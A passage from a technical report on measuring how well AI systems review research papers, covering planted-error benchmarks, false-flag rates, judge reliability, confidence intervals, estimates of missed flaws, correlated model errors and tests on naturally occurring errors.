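| Mathematics | 47 / 55 | 40 / 59 | 59 / 64 |
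| General | 54 / 71 | 41 / 45 | 69 / 81 |

Among general errors, reviewers found the subtle ones, such as typing mistakes, more often than the clear ones, such as invented evidence, because a typing mistake is easier to see. Both kinds count equally towards the total, but a safety team would care far more about invented evidence, so it should look at the detection rate for clear general errors before the overall score. The low rate for subtle citation errors may have another cause. One of these edits only removed "Schechter-like" from a reference to a model, and the sentence is still true, so a reviewer that passes over it has arguably made no mistake.

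### Prompts and tools

With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. The long prompt raised Claude's rate by 17 percentage points and Gemini's by 25, but GPT-5.5's by less than one. In machine learning, it raised all three rates by at least 17 points. A test result therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, so a team that changes the prompt after the test no longer knows its reviewer's detection rate.

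Tools helped only when the prompt led the agent to use them. With the long prompt, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers. It found more errors in the numbers and mathematics than Claude Opus 4.7 did in a single call with the same instructions. With the one-sentence request, it wrote no scripts and found fewer errors than the single call in both fields. It never fetched a cited paper under either prompt, although it could have. This is good evidence for requiring a check, as Skepthical does with citations, rather than leaving it to the agent.

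Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a shorter, 471-word prompt that listed the four kinds of problem to look for. With it, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the astrophysics errors, more than with the long prompt, but 17% of its flags on clean copies were false, compared with 3% under the long prompt. Someone comparing only detection rates would prefer the shorter prompt and miss the increase in false flags.

### False flags on clean copies

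To count false flags, the researchers had GPT-4.1 pick out the definite objections in each review of a clean copy. Two judge models checked objections about citations against the cited papers, and a third broke ties. A program recalculated disputed numbers. A panel of three models judged the general objections, and Skepthical's mathematics module judged the mathematical ones. These checks classed each objection as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous.

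Skepthical's flags were false in 2.8% of cases in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. For the three single models with the long prompt, the rates were 3 to 6% in astrophysics and 12 to 23% in machine learning. Objections to the mathematics were by far the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, they made up half of all false flags, and 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections.

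These verdicts are less certain than those on planted errors, because the judges had no list of known errors to check against. On the general objections, the correlation between two judges' votes was only 0.32 to 0.58. The researchers counted a flag as false only if it was clearly wrong, and they kept ambiguous flags in the denominator. A stricter standard would give higher false-flag rates.

Zubeldia and colleagues call the result a "false-positive rate", but it is a false-flag share, the percentage of flags that are false. This share can rise even when the number of false flags falls. On the 15 clean machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags after the one-sentence request, 12 of them false (9%). With the long prompt it raised 69, 9 of them false (13%). The share rose because the long prompt mainly removed general comments, which are seldom wrong.

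The 13% also can't be used to work out how many papers received a false flag. All nine false flags could be in one paper, or they could be spread over nine of the 15. If all nine were serious, anywhere from 7% to 60% of the papers could have been wrongly flagged as seriously flawed. A team that delays a result whenever its reviewer reports a serious flaw needs to know this share, the false-alarm rate. Zubeldia and colleagues could not have measured it on these papers. Most of the flags on the clean copies were classed as confirmed or ambiguous after checking, so it is unclear how many of the papers were sound to begin with.

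### How far to trust these results

The most serious weakness is the use of Skepthical's mathematics module as a judge. The module has language models extract equations and translate them into code, which an algebra program then checks. If the module misreads an equation, Skepthical may raise a false objection as a reviewer and then uphold it as a judge. The module may also reject another reviewer's correct objection because it can't express the objection in code. Both mistakes would favour Skepthical. They could also distort the 67% for machine learning, where much of the mathematics may not suit this kind of check. Having mathematicians assess a few dozen of these flags would show whether the errors lie in the objections or in the module.

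Skepthical's developers also designed the test, and its four types of error correspond to Skepthical's four modules. They offer some evidence that this overlap did not decide the outcome. They froze the version of Skepthical the day before the astrophysics papers appeared, and they traced the errors it caught in that field to the modules. The numbers module had identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that Skepthical caught, but the citation module only 11 of 21 and the mathematics module only 7 of 31. Skepthical found most of the mathematical errors it caught during its general reading of the paper. Claude did this tracing in a single pass, so the counts are approximate.

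Skepthical also had more resources, since it combines models from three developers and cost $2.41 per paper, while a single model with the long prompt cost $0.55 on average. But it detected only 1.7 percentage points more of the errors in astrophysics than GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt, and 0.6 points more in machine learning, and neither difference was significant. This is weak evidence that an elaborate pipeline finds more errors than one good model with a short checklist, although Skepthical did raise far fewer false flags.

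The choice between lenient and strict rules matters in this test too. When the researchers removed the Google judge and counted ties between the remaining two as misses, Skepthical's detection rate in astrophysics fell from 71% to 63%, and its lead over GPT-5.5 with the long prompt shrank from 9 points to under 3. When they counted ties as catches, Skepthical's rate hardly changed.

The judges did not seem to favour their own developers' models. On average, a judge credited reviews from its own model family less often than the other two judges did, by 1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning. This comparison could not reveal a preference shared by all three judges, such as one for confident writing.

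Only a human check could do that, and the one in this study covers a single astrophysics paper. One of the researchers judged its reviews without knowing which system had written them or what the panel had decided. The researcher agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions, and all five disagreements were over catches that the panel had credited and the researcher rejected. Those five are 11% of the 46 catches the panel credited, close to the 12% in the *ProReviewer* check. Both samples are small, but they suggest that model judges credit somewhat too many catches and that published detection rates are a little too high. Nobody checked the false-flag verdicts by hand, although the judges agreed much less about those.

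### Comparing a flawed paper with its sound twin

A tester can also deal with vague comments by giving the reviewer the sound version of each paper in a separate session. Suppose the tester plants an overbroad conclusion in 100 papers, and the reviewer asks for a discussion of generalisability in 60 of them. A lenient judge might credit 60 catches. But if the reviewer makes the same request for 52 of the 100 sound versions, the flaw can account for only about eight of the 60 requests.

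Reviews of the same paper vary from one run to the next, so the tester has to run the reviewer several times on each version. The tester also needs a third version with a harmless edit, again as a control for reactions to the edit itself.

Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, automated this kind of comparison. Their system extracts a paper's research logic, or how its results support its interpretations and claims. It makes some edits that keep the logic sound and others that break it, runs AI reviewers on the different versions, and compares the reviews. The dataset covers 138 papers from machine learning and language technology conferences held between 2023 and 2025. Each paper has three flawed versions. One has a conclusion that no longer fits its result, another overstates a finding, and the third changes a result so that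 it contradicts the conclusion it used to support.

Dycke and Gurevych found that these flaws had no significant effect on the reviews. This is striking because the flaws concern exactly what a reviewer of a safety argument must judge. The reviewers may still have noticed some flaws, since a small effect can be lost in the variation between runs. The study was first released in August 2025, so the reviewers it tested are also older than those in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues. Dycke and Gurevych recommend controlled tests, repeated measurements, and using AI reviewers together with people.

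The later *ProReviewer* test drew on the same dataset, and its best detection rate of 27% is compatible with this result. If a reviewer mentions the flaw in a quarter of cases or fewer, its reviews of flawed and sound papers may look much alike on average. The 27% also counts matches only in reviews of flawed papers, and it doesn't subtract comments that the reviewer would have made about the sound version anyway.

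Matching complements a paired comparison, which shows whether the flaw changed the reviews but not which comment caught it. However, matching depends on the judge. To test the judge, the tester can give it the description of a planted flaw and a review of the sound twin. Any catch the judge credits is a mistake, unless the original paper had a similar natural flaw. This measures how lenient the judge is with little effort, since people only need to look into the surprising cases.

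### When the verdict does not depend on the flaws

Many AI reviewers also give an overall score, which is much easier to record than comments but a poor substitute for them, as the August 2026 audit *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* shows. It tested two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. Reading only the text, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. The researcher also had Qwen act as editor and decide which papers to accept. Its decisions matched the conference's in 60.6% of cases, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average AI score of at least 6.

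The audit also included 145 planted errors in 55 of the papers. To count as a catch, an objection had to give the right location and the right explanation, with a quotation as evidence. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers, figures and claims. The audit doesn't report a false-flag share, so it isn't clear whether the extra catches came with more wrong objections.

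Detection rates varied widely by type of error. With the ordinary request and text alone, Pixtral caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims and 36% of the contradictory numbers, while Qwen caught 28% and 1%. Neither caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. With the figures added, both models gave higher scores and were less likely to find errors. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had not received.

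The same design allowed a test of affiliation bias. Each manuscript appeared in three versions: without author details, with affiliations at famous universities, and with affiliations at invented minor ones. Average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 respectively for Qwen, and 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08 for Pixtral. Detection did not differ significantly either. This offers limited reassurance, because a reviewer that gives nearly every paper a 7 has little room to favour anyone. The result may not hold for a reviewer whose scores respond to quality.

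In the audit, Pixtral proposed the planted errors, reviewed the papers, and judged whether its own and Qwen's reviews had caught the errors. It also did better than Qwen as a reviewer. A person checked 63 of Pixtral's judgements and agreed with 58, at similar rates for the two reviewers, so Pixtral probably didn't strongly favour its own reviews when judging. But it may still have found the errors it proposed easier to spot. Both models are much older than the leading systems of late 2026, so the audit's design is more useful than its detection rates.

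### Flaws that never reach the report

*ProReviewer*'s working log makes it possible to count the flaws that the agent found but did not report. The log contains observations, open questions, and claims from the paper, each claim with a note on whether the evidence supports it. Every strength and weakness in the agent's review must cite entries in the log.

The researchers examined 50 missed errors of each of the three kinds in the Dycke and Gurevych dataset. When the planted error was a conclusion that did not fit its result, the log contained the problem in 44% of the missed cases. In one case, the agent had marked a claim as weak because it overstated the results, but the final review mentioned only missing baselines and too few ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time). The reviews reported 27% of all errors of this kind. If the sample is representative, the log contained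 about 59%, more than twice as many.

Among the other misses, about half of those with an altered result happened because the agent had not compared the number with the relevant table or figure. The hardest errors reversed a causal claim, so that "A causes B" became "B causes A". These made up 12 of the 50 missed errors in findings. The reviews touched on only three of the 12, and too vaguely to count as catches.

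The reviewer should not be credited with everything in its log. People who rely on the review will not see the log, and a log with dozens of entries is like a review with no cap on comments. Entries can also be wrong. Two people checked 172 entries that reviews had cited and found that 87% represented the paper accurately. Many of the errors came from reading the wrong row or column of a table.

A tester should therefore score the report, and also score the log to find out why the report fell short. If the flaw is missing from both, the reviewer needs to read more carefully or reason better. If the flaw is only in the log, the reviewer may just need a better way of choosing which problems to report. For an important safety paper, a person could also read the claims the reviewer marked as weak, which takes far less time than reviewing the paper again.

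## Estimating how many flaws the reviewer misses

A detection rate comes from a test in which the tester has a list of the flaws. For work without such a list, a safety team wants to know how many flaws remain after the reviewer has read it, and how likely a particular paper is to be flawed when the reviewer has reported nothing. The team can derive both numbers from the detection rate, but only with further assumptions, some of which affect the answers far more than others. Litvak's psychology benchmark is a convenient worked example because he published the count for every system.

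### Litvak's results

Litvak chose a varied set of ten permissively licensed papers from OSF, a public research repository. He planted ten errors in each, spread evenly over his 62 categories. The table gives the results.

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
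| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | $0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Together they caught 93, all but the seven omissions. The systems had different strengths, which the totals don't show. Refine.ink led on study design, statistical errors and internal consistency, but was among the weakest on causal inference, incomplete reporting and generalisability.

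The benchmark has no count of false flags. Because Litvak's hand checks were incomplete, the headline figure could also be too high or too low. If the seven uncaught omissions were not flaws, GPT-5.5 caught 71 of 93, or 76%. If the judging model wrongly credited catches at the same rate as the panel that Zubeldia and colleagues checked by hand (5 of 46), only about 63 of the 71 catches would be correct. Litvak is somewhat reassured by the similar result from Nguyen and colleagues, whose best configuration recovered 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight other subject areas. But the papers and errors were different, so the match may be a coincidence.

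### How exact is 71%?

Suppose the 100 errors are a random sample of all the errors Litvak might have planted. The textbook 95% interval for GPT-5.5's true detection rate on such errors is then the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of errors. With p = 0.71 and n = 100, the interval is 71% plus or minus 9 percentage points.

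*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this formula for small tests. In its simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If a reviewer raises no alarm on any of 20 sound papers, for example, the formula estimates a false-alarm rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty. The paper recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that works better on small samples. The Wilson interval is 0 to 16% for those 20 papers, and 61 to 79% for 71 catches out of 100.

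This still treats the 100 errors as independent, although they came ten to a paper. If GPT-5.5 read one paper badly, it may have missed several errors there for that reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) accounts for grouped questions by adding a term to the squared standard error for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive if both results are above average or both are below. With ten errors in every paper, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for two errors in the same paper. The 100 errors then carry as much information as 100/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones. The correlations below are illustrative.

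| Correlation within a paper (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent errors | 95% interval for 71% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 61–79% |
| 0.1 | 53 | 58–81% |
| 0.3 | 27 | 52–85% |
| 1 | 10 | 41–90% |

In the last row, the reviewer catches either every flaw in a paper or none, so the test amounts to ten observations. Correlations in real tests vary a good deal. When Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled on one reading-comprehension test and grew by only a tenth on another.

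For planted errors, the best evidence suggests that catches within a paper are close to independent. Zubeldia and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random, which preserves any grouping. GPT-5.5's 61% in astrophysics had an interval of plus or minus 6.6 points, no wider than the simple formula gives. The number of catches per paper varied only about 4% more than independence would predict. They also found that an error's chance of detection did not depend measurably on how severe the other errors in the same copy were.

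However, every paper in that test had the same mix of error types and severities, which evens out the counts, and each copy had four errors, whereas Litvak's had ten. Nobody has tested whether the presence of other errors changes detection. Drawing whole papers at random, which is also how the software library *evalci* (2026) handles grouped items, can give intervals that are too narrow when there are few papers. Miller's correction had the same problem in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped tests, where only a Bayesian model that let each group have its own difficulty gave the right coverage. For ten papers, 58 to 81% is probably a fair working interval. Litvak's outputs are public, so someone could replace this guess with a calculation.

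Running the reviewer again on the same papers would hardly narrow the interval. Miller splits the uncertainty into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers, and repetition reduces only the second. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors, which suggests that the second part was already small. Testing more papers would help. To estimate a rate of 71% to within 5 points either way, a tester needs about 316 independent errors. With ρ at 0.1, that means either 316 papers with one error each or about 600 errors in 60 papers, so planting ten per paper is better if suitable papers are scarce.

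The intervals also make the ranking uncertain. GPT-5.5 caught five more errors with high reasoning than without, but the margin on that difference would be about 13 points if the two scores came from separate sets of errors. Both settings were tested on the same errors, so the error-by-error comparison Miller recommends would reduce the margin to about 9 points if the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.5, which is still larger than the five-point difference. The highest of eleven scores also tends to include some good luck, so GPT-5.5 would probably score a little below 71 on ten new papers.

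### From planted flaws to natural ones

A tester can apply the software engineers' seeding estimate to papers. If they contain N natural flaws and the reviewer detects a share d of them, it should find about N × d. Turning this round gives the estimate:

natural flaws = confirmed natural flaws found ÷ detection rate

Suppose GPT-5.5 reads a batch of new papers and specialists confirm 20 of the flaws it reports. If it detects 71% of natural flaws, the papers contain about 28, and it missed about eight. The specialists' confirmation is essential. In Litvak's test, roughly 440 of GPT-5.5's 512 comments matched no planted error, and counting all of them as natural flaws would put the estimated total above 600 for ten papers.

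The estimate assumes that the reviewer finds natural flaws at the same rate as planted ones. If natural flaws are half as detectable, the detection rate d falls to 35.5%, and the same 20 confirmed flaws imply a total of 56. The number missed rises from eight to 36. Varying d across the 61–79% interval changes the total much less, from 33 to 25, so a larger test of the same kind would reduce the smaller of the two uncertainties. The assumption has a poor record in software. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports that seeding has predicted the remaining easy errors well and the hard ones badly.

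Even if planted flaws of each type are as easy to detect as natural ones, a single overall detection rate can give a wrong estimate when the mix of types differs. Suppose a reviewer detects 90% of contradictions and 10% of omissions. If the tester plants three contradictions for every omission, the reviewer's overall detection rate is 70%. The reviewer then finds 18 natural contradictions and two natural omissions in new papers. Dividing these 20 flaws by the overall rate gives an estimate of about 29 flaws in total. Dividing the count for each type by that type's detection rate gives 20 contradictions and 20 omissions, or 40 flaws in total.

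Litvak proposes something similar to find out which errors are common in real papers. If systems catch only 10% of some type, he would estimate that there are ten times as many as they find. He adds that this fails for any type that no system can catch, because there are no finds to multiply. The estimate is also unstable for rarely caught types. In the invented example, finding one more natural omission would raise the estimated total by ten.

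Another method, capture-recapture, needs no planted flaws. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects remain in a document from the overlap between its inspectors' finds. If one inspector finds *a* defects, another finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that many defects found by only one inspector suggest that many more remain, and notes that usable results need at least four inspectors. The method uses only natural flaws, so it avoids the question of whether planted flaws resemble them, but it assumes that the inspectors' finds are independent.

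A tester can check that assumption with planted errors, because the true total is known. In astrophysics, Zubeldia and colleagues' own system Skepthical caught about 125 of the 177 errors, and Claude Code with the long prompt caught 108. The correlation between their results was 0.27, which implies that both systems caught about 87 of the same errors. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 155. The two systems caught 146 errors between them, so a tester without the list of planted errors would have concluded that nine remained, when there were actually 31.

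The estimate was too low mainly because citation errors were hard for both systems to catch and numerical errors were easy. The two systems therefore caught more of the same flaws than they would have by chance, and the formula treats a large overlap as evidence that few flaws were missed. Among citation errors alone, the correlation was only about 0.04, and the formula gives 42 errors when there were 45. Estimating each type separately therefore removes much of the bias, but some remains if certain flaws are hard for every reviewer for reasons the tester has not thought of.

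### What pooling adds

The same dependence limits what a team gains by combining reviewers. If the systems' misses were independent and all errors were equally hard, we would expect about 0.015 of Litvak's 100 errors to escape all eleven systems, but seven did. With fully independent misses, the two best systems together would have missed about ten errors, and the three best about four. So the eleven systems together caught about as many errors as two to three good independent reviewers would.

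That is still a large improvement on one reviewer, and most of it is cheap. Together, the nine general-purpose entries caught 91 errors for less than $2 per paper. The two commercial tools caught two more, but cost about $500 across the ten papers plus a subscription. Refine.ink looks more useful when paired with a single model, since Litvak found that it added more to the best model's catches than any other system did. Repeated runs of one model added nothing, so the gain comes from using different models.

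Reading the comments is a bigger burden than producing them. The eleven entries produced 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates or wrong. False alarms also accumulate across reviewers. If eleven reviewers each independently reported a serious flaw in 10% of sound papers (an invented rate), at least one would do so in 69% of sound papers.

It is harder to establish how much AI reviewers have in common beyond finding the same flaws difficult. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, and pairs of human reviewers in 3%. Kim and colleagues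 conclude that a panel of AI reviewers would probably narrow the range of perspectives. Part of the gap may arise because each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms and would naturally choose the most prominent. The study also measured overlap in the criticisms reviewers raised, which could be quite different from overlap in the flaws they missed.

Research on other tasks points to stronger dependence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often agree even when both are wrong. On one collection of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than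 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

Both that paper and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors. The second corrected for the agreement that higher accuracy alone produces, and found similarity only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. If the trend also holds for reviewing, pooling will help less as models improve, while the remaining flaws become harder for people to spot.

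The correlations measured so far between reviewing systems are much lower. Zubeldia and colleagues found values between 0.2 and 0.54 among six reviewers or groups of reviewers, and the highest was between two that worked much like an ordinary referee with no special instructions. Reviewers can look in many places in a paper, so their misses plausibly coincide less than their answers to a fixed question. This evidence is the closest to the task and deserves more weight than the forecasting result. But it comes from 15 papers with planted errors that somebody thought of, so it is weak evidence about flaws that every model might tend to overlook.

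### From a rate to a verdict on one paper

When the reviewer reports no serious flaw in a paper, a safety team needs to know the probability that the paper is seriously flawed anyway. This depends on the share of similar papers that are flawed (the base rate), the detection rate, and the false-alarm rate. The table shows the results for 1,000 papers with each of two reviewers. All the inputs are illustrative, including the 30% base rate and the 10% false-alarm rate.

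| | Detects 70% | Detects 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers flagged | 210 | 105 |
| Flawed papers not flagged | 90 | 195 |
| Sound papers flagged | 70 | 70 |
| Sound papers not flagged | 630 | 630 |
| Chance that an unflagged paper is flawed | 90 of 720, or 12.5% | 195 of 825, or 24% |
| Chance that a flagged paper is sound | 70 of 280, or 25% | 70 of 175, or 40% |

Before anyone reviewed the paper, its chance of being flawed was 30%. If the better reviewer finds no flaw, that chance falls to 12.5%, which is a useful reduction but still means one such paper in eight is flawed. If the weaker reviewer finds none, it falls only to 24%. A team whose reviewer detected 70% of planted flaws, but detects natural ones only half as often, would believe the chance was 12.5% when it was really 24%.

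The base rate of flawed papers matters just as much. A paper that the better reviewer doesn't flag has a 3.6% chance of being flawed if one paper in ten is flawed, and a 33% chance if six in ten are. A planted-flaw test cannot supply the base rate, because the tester decides how many papers to damage. Specialists have to estimate it by examining a random sample of the work in question.

The detection rate in this calculation is the share of flawed papers that the reviewer flags, whereas Litvak's 71% is the share of individual errors caught. The two are the same if each flawed paper has one flaw. If a paper has three serious flaws and the reviewer catches each independently with 71% probability, it will catch at least one, and so flag the paper, 98% of the time, but it will catch all three only 36% of the time. If the authors then correct everything it reported, the paper will still be flawed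 about two times in three.

The false-alarm rate affects how far a flag can be trusted much more than how far the absence of a flag can be. If a reviewer wrongly flags one of ten sound papers, its measured false-alarm rate is 10%, but the Wilson interval runs from 2 to 40%. Over that range, the chance that an unflagged paper is flawed rises only from 12 to 18%, while the chance that a flagged paper is sound rises from 6 to 57%. Ten sound papers are therefore far too few for a team that plans to delay work whenever its reviewer flags a paper.

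Now suppose three such reviewers all report nothing. If their results are independent, the chance that the paper is flawed drops from 12.5% to 1.6%. But suppose a fifth of flawed papers have a flaw that none of the reviewers can recognise, so they treat these papers exactly like sound ones. Each reviewer can still flag 70% of flawed papers overall by doing better on the rest, so testing reviewers individually would not reveal the problem. Of the 1,000 papers, the reviewers cannot distinguish 60 flawed ones from the 700 sound ones. If three reviewers report nothing, the chance that the paper is flawed is then 8%. With a hundred reviewers it would be practically the same, because 60 is 7.9% of 760.

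For this reason, reviewers' agreement that a paper is sound is only weak evidence that it is. Adding reviewers is a very good way to catch flaws that one of them might miss by chance, but it doesn't help with flaws they all miss. Those shared misses limit how far the miss rate can fall, and the team can't estimate that limit by counting how many reviewers agree. Planted flaws can reveal some of the shared misses, as Litvak's seven omissions did, but only the kinds that somebody thought to plant.

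### When the figure expires

A detection rate describes a particular reviewer at the time of the test and can go out of date. For example, later models may train on the test items once they are public. Litvak released his papers, errors and model outputs, and accepts that publishing the test set "kills its utility". He considers the method more valuable than the items, since anyone can find ten new papers and repeat the test.

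Even if nothing leaks, a test can become too easy as reviewers improve. If a future reviewer catches 98 of 100 errors, the Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from 93 to 99%. The miss rate, which is what the team wants to know, could then be anywhere from under 1% to 7%. The team will need larger and harder tests to measure how often better reviewers miss flaws.

The easiest change to overlook is an update to the model itself. Several of the model names Litvak used have no date in them, and providers update the model while keeping the same name. The two commercial tools show no version at all. He therefore listed the date of every run, so readers at least know how old each result is. An update may not make a model a better reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors, while the older Opus 4.6 caught 59. The difference could be chance, but it gives no reason to assume that a newer version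 keeps the old rate. Using a fixed version helps only until the provider withdraws it. Zubeldia and colleagues expect this to happen to the models they tested, after which nobody will be able to reproduce their results exactly.

Repeating a test is affordable, though. The complete run by Zubeldia and colleagues, including planting the errors and judging the reviews, cost about $520 for astrophysics and $410 for machine learning, and covered at least 15 reviewer configurations in each field. A team with one reviewer would pay much less in model fees, although checking by hand would add to the cost. It could repeat the test on new papers whenever the provider announces a change, and at regular intervals to catch unannounced changes. Each repeat needs enough planted errors to detect a decline. If a reviewer's true detection rate fell from 71% to 50%, comparing its score on 30 new errors with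 the original score on 100 would show a statistically significant drop only about half the time.

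## Comparing planted flaws with errors that arose naturally

A detection rate on planted flaws helps a safety team only if the reviewer finds natural flaws about as often. The seeding estimate in the previous section assumes this. Testers can check it by giving reviewers papers with natural flaws that somebody has already confirmed. This is the first test of transfer, and probably the easiest to pass, since both kinds of flaw come from ordinary papers on which experts can usually agree. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that their types of planted error may not match the mix in real papers.

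### Where confirmed natural flaws come from

A natural flaw can enter a test set only after somebody has caught it, so the mix of flaws in the set depends partly on who caught them and why they made them public.

Retractions are the best-known source of naturally occurring errors, but many have nothing to do with mistakes in the text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examines retracted papers in a collection used to train language models. The retraction notices cite errors or unreliable results for 27% of them, paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) or manipulated peer review for 22%, and duplicated or manipulated images for 17%. Retractions also come in waves as journals clean up their back issues. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) counts 6,782 papers retracted for paper-mill reasons in 2023, up from 246 in 2020. Because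 a retraction often comes years after publication, an AI reviewer may have seen both the paper and the notice in training. The collection contained about one in three of the retracted papers the first study searched for.

Published corrections, or errata, cover milder errors but depend on authors being willing to correct themselves. Withdrawn preprints have the same limitation. Authors who withdraw a paper from the preprint server arXiv can leave a comment giving the reason, which may be as short as "due to a flaw in Lemma 9". Most of the usable cases are in mathematics and physics, where one wrong step can invalidate a paper. An author whose experiment merely fails to support the paper's conclusion has less reason to withdraw the paper, and may not agree that anything is wrong.

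Testers can also ask experts to read papers and list the flaws. This doesn't require anyone to have noticed the flaws before, but the experts may miss some. The reviewers in the *BMJ* trial found about three of nine major errors. If the experts only check what an AI reviewer has flagged, they can measure its precision but can't tell what it missed.

Errors that were caught in past papers could be easier or harder to find than the errors in a new submission. Somebody noticed them, so they are probably easier to find than errors that nobody has noticed yet. But they also survived the authors' own checks, and often peer review, so they may be harder to find than the average error in a first draft.

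### Errors that the authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes SPOT, a test set built from withdrawn arXiv papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. The researchers used a language model to select comments that pointed to a specific place in a paper, and dropped errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code. They then kept only papers published from 2024 onwards and errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. This left 83 papers with 91 errors, from more than 27,000 candidates.

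OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models tested, with a detection rate of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Its detection rate varied widely by type of error. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs, but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 was much worse at proofs but found 44.4% of the duplicated figures in four attempts.

The mix of errors in SPOT depends heavily on where they came from. It has 37 errors in equations or proofs and 27 duplicated figures, and would have had more of the latter if Son and colleagues had not limited them. Only two of the 91 errors concern the setup of an experiment. This surely reflects what PubPeer commenters look for and what authors will admit, since badly designed experiments are not that rare. A safety team would learn almost nothing from SPOT about whether a reviewer can detect a badly designed experiment.

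Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used only withdrawn arXiv papers. They started with 6,018 papers whose authors had cited a critical error, and kept 1,225 whose comments clearly described it. They excluded errors that a reader could not find in the manuscript, such as a bug in the code or unreliable raw data. o3 found the stated error in 48.2% of a random test set of 245 papers when it could list up to five problems per paper.

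o3 found 21% of one set of natural errors and 48% of another. The second set has almost no duplicated figures, and over half of its papers are in mathematics, where o3 was strongest. The judging also differed. Zhang and Abernethy credited a catch only if two judge models agreed that it matched the authors' comment. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would have credited o3 with 80.4%, and the other judge alone would have credited it with 50.2%. A tester who compares planted with natural flaws must therefore keep the judge and the mix of errors the same, or the comparison may only reflect differences in those.

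### Newer results on the same errors

Both studies tested models from the first half of 2025. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the 29 SPOT errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single call. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) found 89.7% using the same model. PAT divides a paper into segments, spends more computation on the difficult ones, and combines the findings.

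Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with o3's 21.1%, and attribute the improvement to newer models and to a grader that accepts equivalent descriptions of an error in different words. A third reason is that the 21.1% covers every error type in SPOT, including duplicated figures. o3 had already reached 62.6% on equations and proofs, although it needed four attempts. The gap between 55% and 90% is better evidence, because both results come from the same papers and grader, and one of the researchers checked every grade. However, PAT was tested on only 29 errors, so its Wilson interval still runs from 74% to 96%.

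Contamination could have raised both scores. The SPOT papers date from 2024, so later models may have trained on the withdrawal notices. PAT also uses Google search to check its findings, and Jayaram and colleagues don't mention blocking the notices. Zhang and Abernethy had turned web search off for this reason. The results also don't include the share of PAT's flags that were false, so it isn't clear how many wrong objections a reader of its reports would have to work through.

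Gemini 3.1 Pro has been tested on both kinds of flaw, which allows a rough comparison. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, it caught 45% of the planted mathematical errors in astrophysics and 62% in machine learning. It caught 55% of SPOT's natural errors. The two tests used different prompts, papers and judges, so the similar rates may be a coincidence. But the results give no sign that natural errors in mathematics are much harder to find than planted ones.

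### The same systems on both kinds of flaw

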